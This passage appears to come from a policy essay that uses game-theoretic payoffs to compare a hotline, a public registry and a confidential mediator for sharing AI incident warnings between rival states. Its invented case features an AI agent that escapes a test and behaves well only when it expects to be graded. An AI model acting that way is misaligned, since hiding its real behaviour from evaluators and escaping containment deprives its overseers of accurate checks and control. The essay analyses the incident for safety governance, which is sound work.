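The body would have good security reasons to leave out technical details. Eurasia Review suggests keeping working attack methods and weaknesses in active defences out of public databases, while giving regulators and affected operators fuller reports in confidence. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) likewise accepts that each company's measures for protecting its models must stay secret, even if rivals develop common standards. But B also needs technical details to check a rival's warning, and each one the body removes makes B more dependent on A's word. Randomly changing the details would be worse than removing them, because B's engineers might look for the fault in the wrong place.

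### A confidential mediator and a public registry

A mediator can help only if B doesn't know exactly what A reported, but a public registry lets everyone see what has gone wrong. If the registry publishes A's report before B acts, it reveals the warning the mediator withheld. Even a monthly count of reported shared faults could reveal it, as a careless auditor's announcement could.

Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making lessons public, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. This works better for thousands of pilots than for two rival countries, because each country would know that a new lesson about a training method came from the other if it had not reported the incident itself.

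SAFE would collect reports and publish findings through the same exchange. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to security limits. If both periods start on the same day, a mediator would have about three and a half weeks before B learned what A had reported. That may be enough for a quick decision about a deployment but not for a fault that takes months to reproduce.

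Publishing its records later would help the mediator. Once B's own tests had settled the question, the body could release A's original report, its own advice to B and the result of the coin toss. Outsiders could then check whether the body had followed the rule, and B could check whether A had told the truth.

One organisation could therefore run both, if the registry covered the visible facts of each incident and the mediator handled the disputed cause. It would need separate staff for each role and a fixed publication date that nobody could bring forward. Two organisations would be safer, because the registry's staff couldn't leak a report they never received. Journalists and legislators would also more readily trust a registry whose managers had not promised to keep warnings secret. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) observes that existing proposals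 for AI reporting already have conflicting designs and goals. A single body that tried to satisfy them all would probably drop the mediator's secrecy first.

### One fault under three designs

In an invented case, states A and B both train AI agents by having an older model grade their work. One of A's agents escapes from a test, and the news becomes public. A's engineers find that the agent had learned to behave well only when it expected to be graded. The cause could be a bug in A's grading software, or it could be the training method, in which case B's agents probably have the fault too. B thinks the two causes are equally likely and needs ten weeks to find out for itself which one it was.

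B can pause its largest training run, restrict its agents by taking them off the internet, or carry on. The payoffs are the same as in the three-response game. A's engineers have just established that the method is the cause.

A tells B over a direct hotline that the training method is dangerous. B learns nothing from the warning because it knows A would say this even if A had found a bug in its own software. B restricts its agents and keeps training them with the faulty method for another ten weeks.

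In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adding a joint review after each incident, which could eventually expose a lie. But B could not deter A merely by threatening never to believe it again, because in this game A's average payoff is 1 both when it always tells the truth and B believes it, and when B ignores it completely. A gains 1 by lying about a local bug, so exposure would have to reduce A's payoff by more than that in some other way, perhaps through sanctions or the loss of a trade deal.

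**Public registry.** A posts the same claim for everyone to read. Without details, the post is no more convincing to B than a telephone call. If A adds enough detail for independent researchers to reproduce the fault in two weeks, B learns the truth then and pauses eight weeks earlier than it would have on its own. A may refuse, because the details could help attackers or reveal how it trains its models. If the details were harmless to publish, B could infer from their absence that there was no shared fault, since a state with a real one would have posted them.

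**Confidential mediator.** A reports the fault to the body, which under the 60% rule has a 60% chance of advising B to pause. If it does, B knows that the method is at fault and pauses at once. If it instead advises restrictions, B puts the chance that it has the fault at about 35%, restricts its agents and keeps training them until its own tests are done.

| Design | If the method is at fault, B | If A's software is at fault, B | B's average payoff |
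|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Restricts | Restricts | 2 |
| Registry, bare claim | Restricts | Restricts | 2 |
| Registry, with a test B can run immediately | Pauses | Carries on | 3 |
| Mediator | Pauses (60%) or restricts (40%) | Restricts (75%) or carries on (25%) | 2.43 |

A quick test is better for B than any mediator, so the body should first ask A whether it can supply such a test. If A can't, B is better off with the mediator than with the hotline, provided that A doesn't call B when the coin toss goes against A. If B comes to expect that call, the scheme fails and B goes back to restricting its agents every time.
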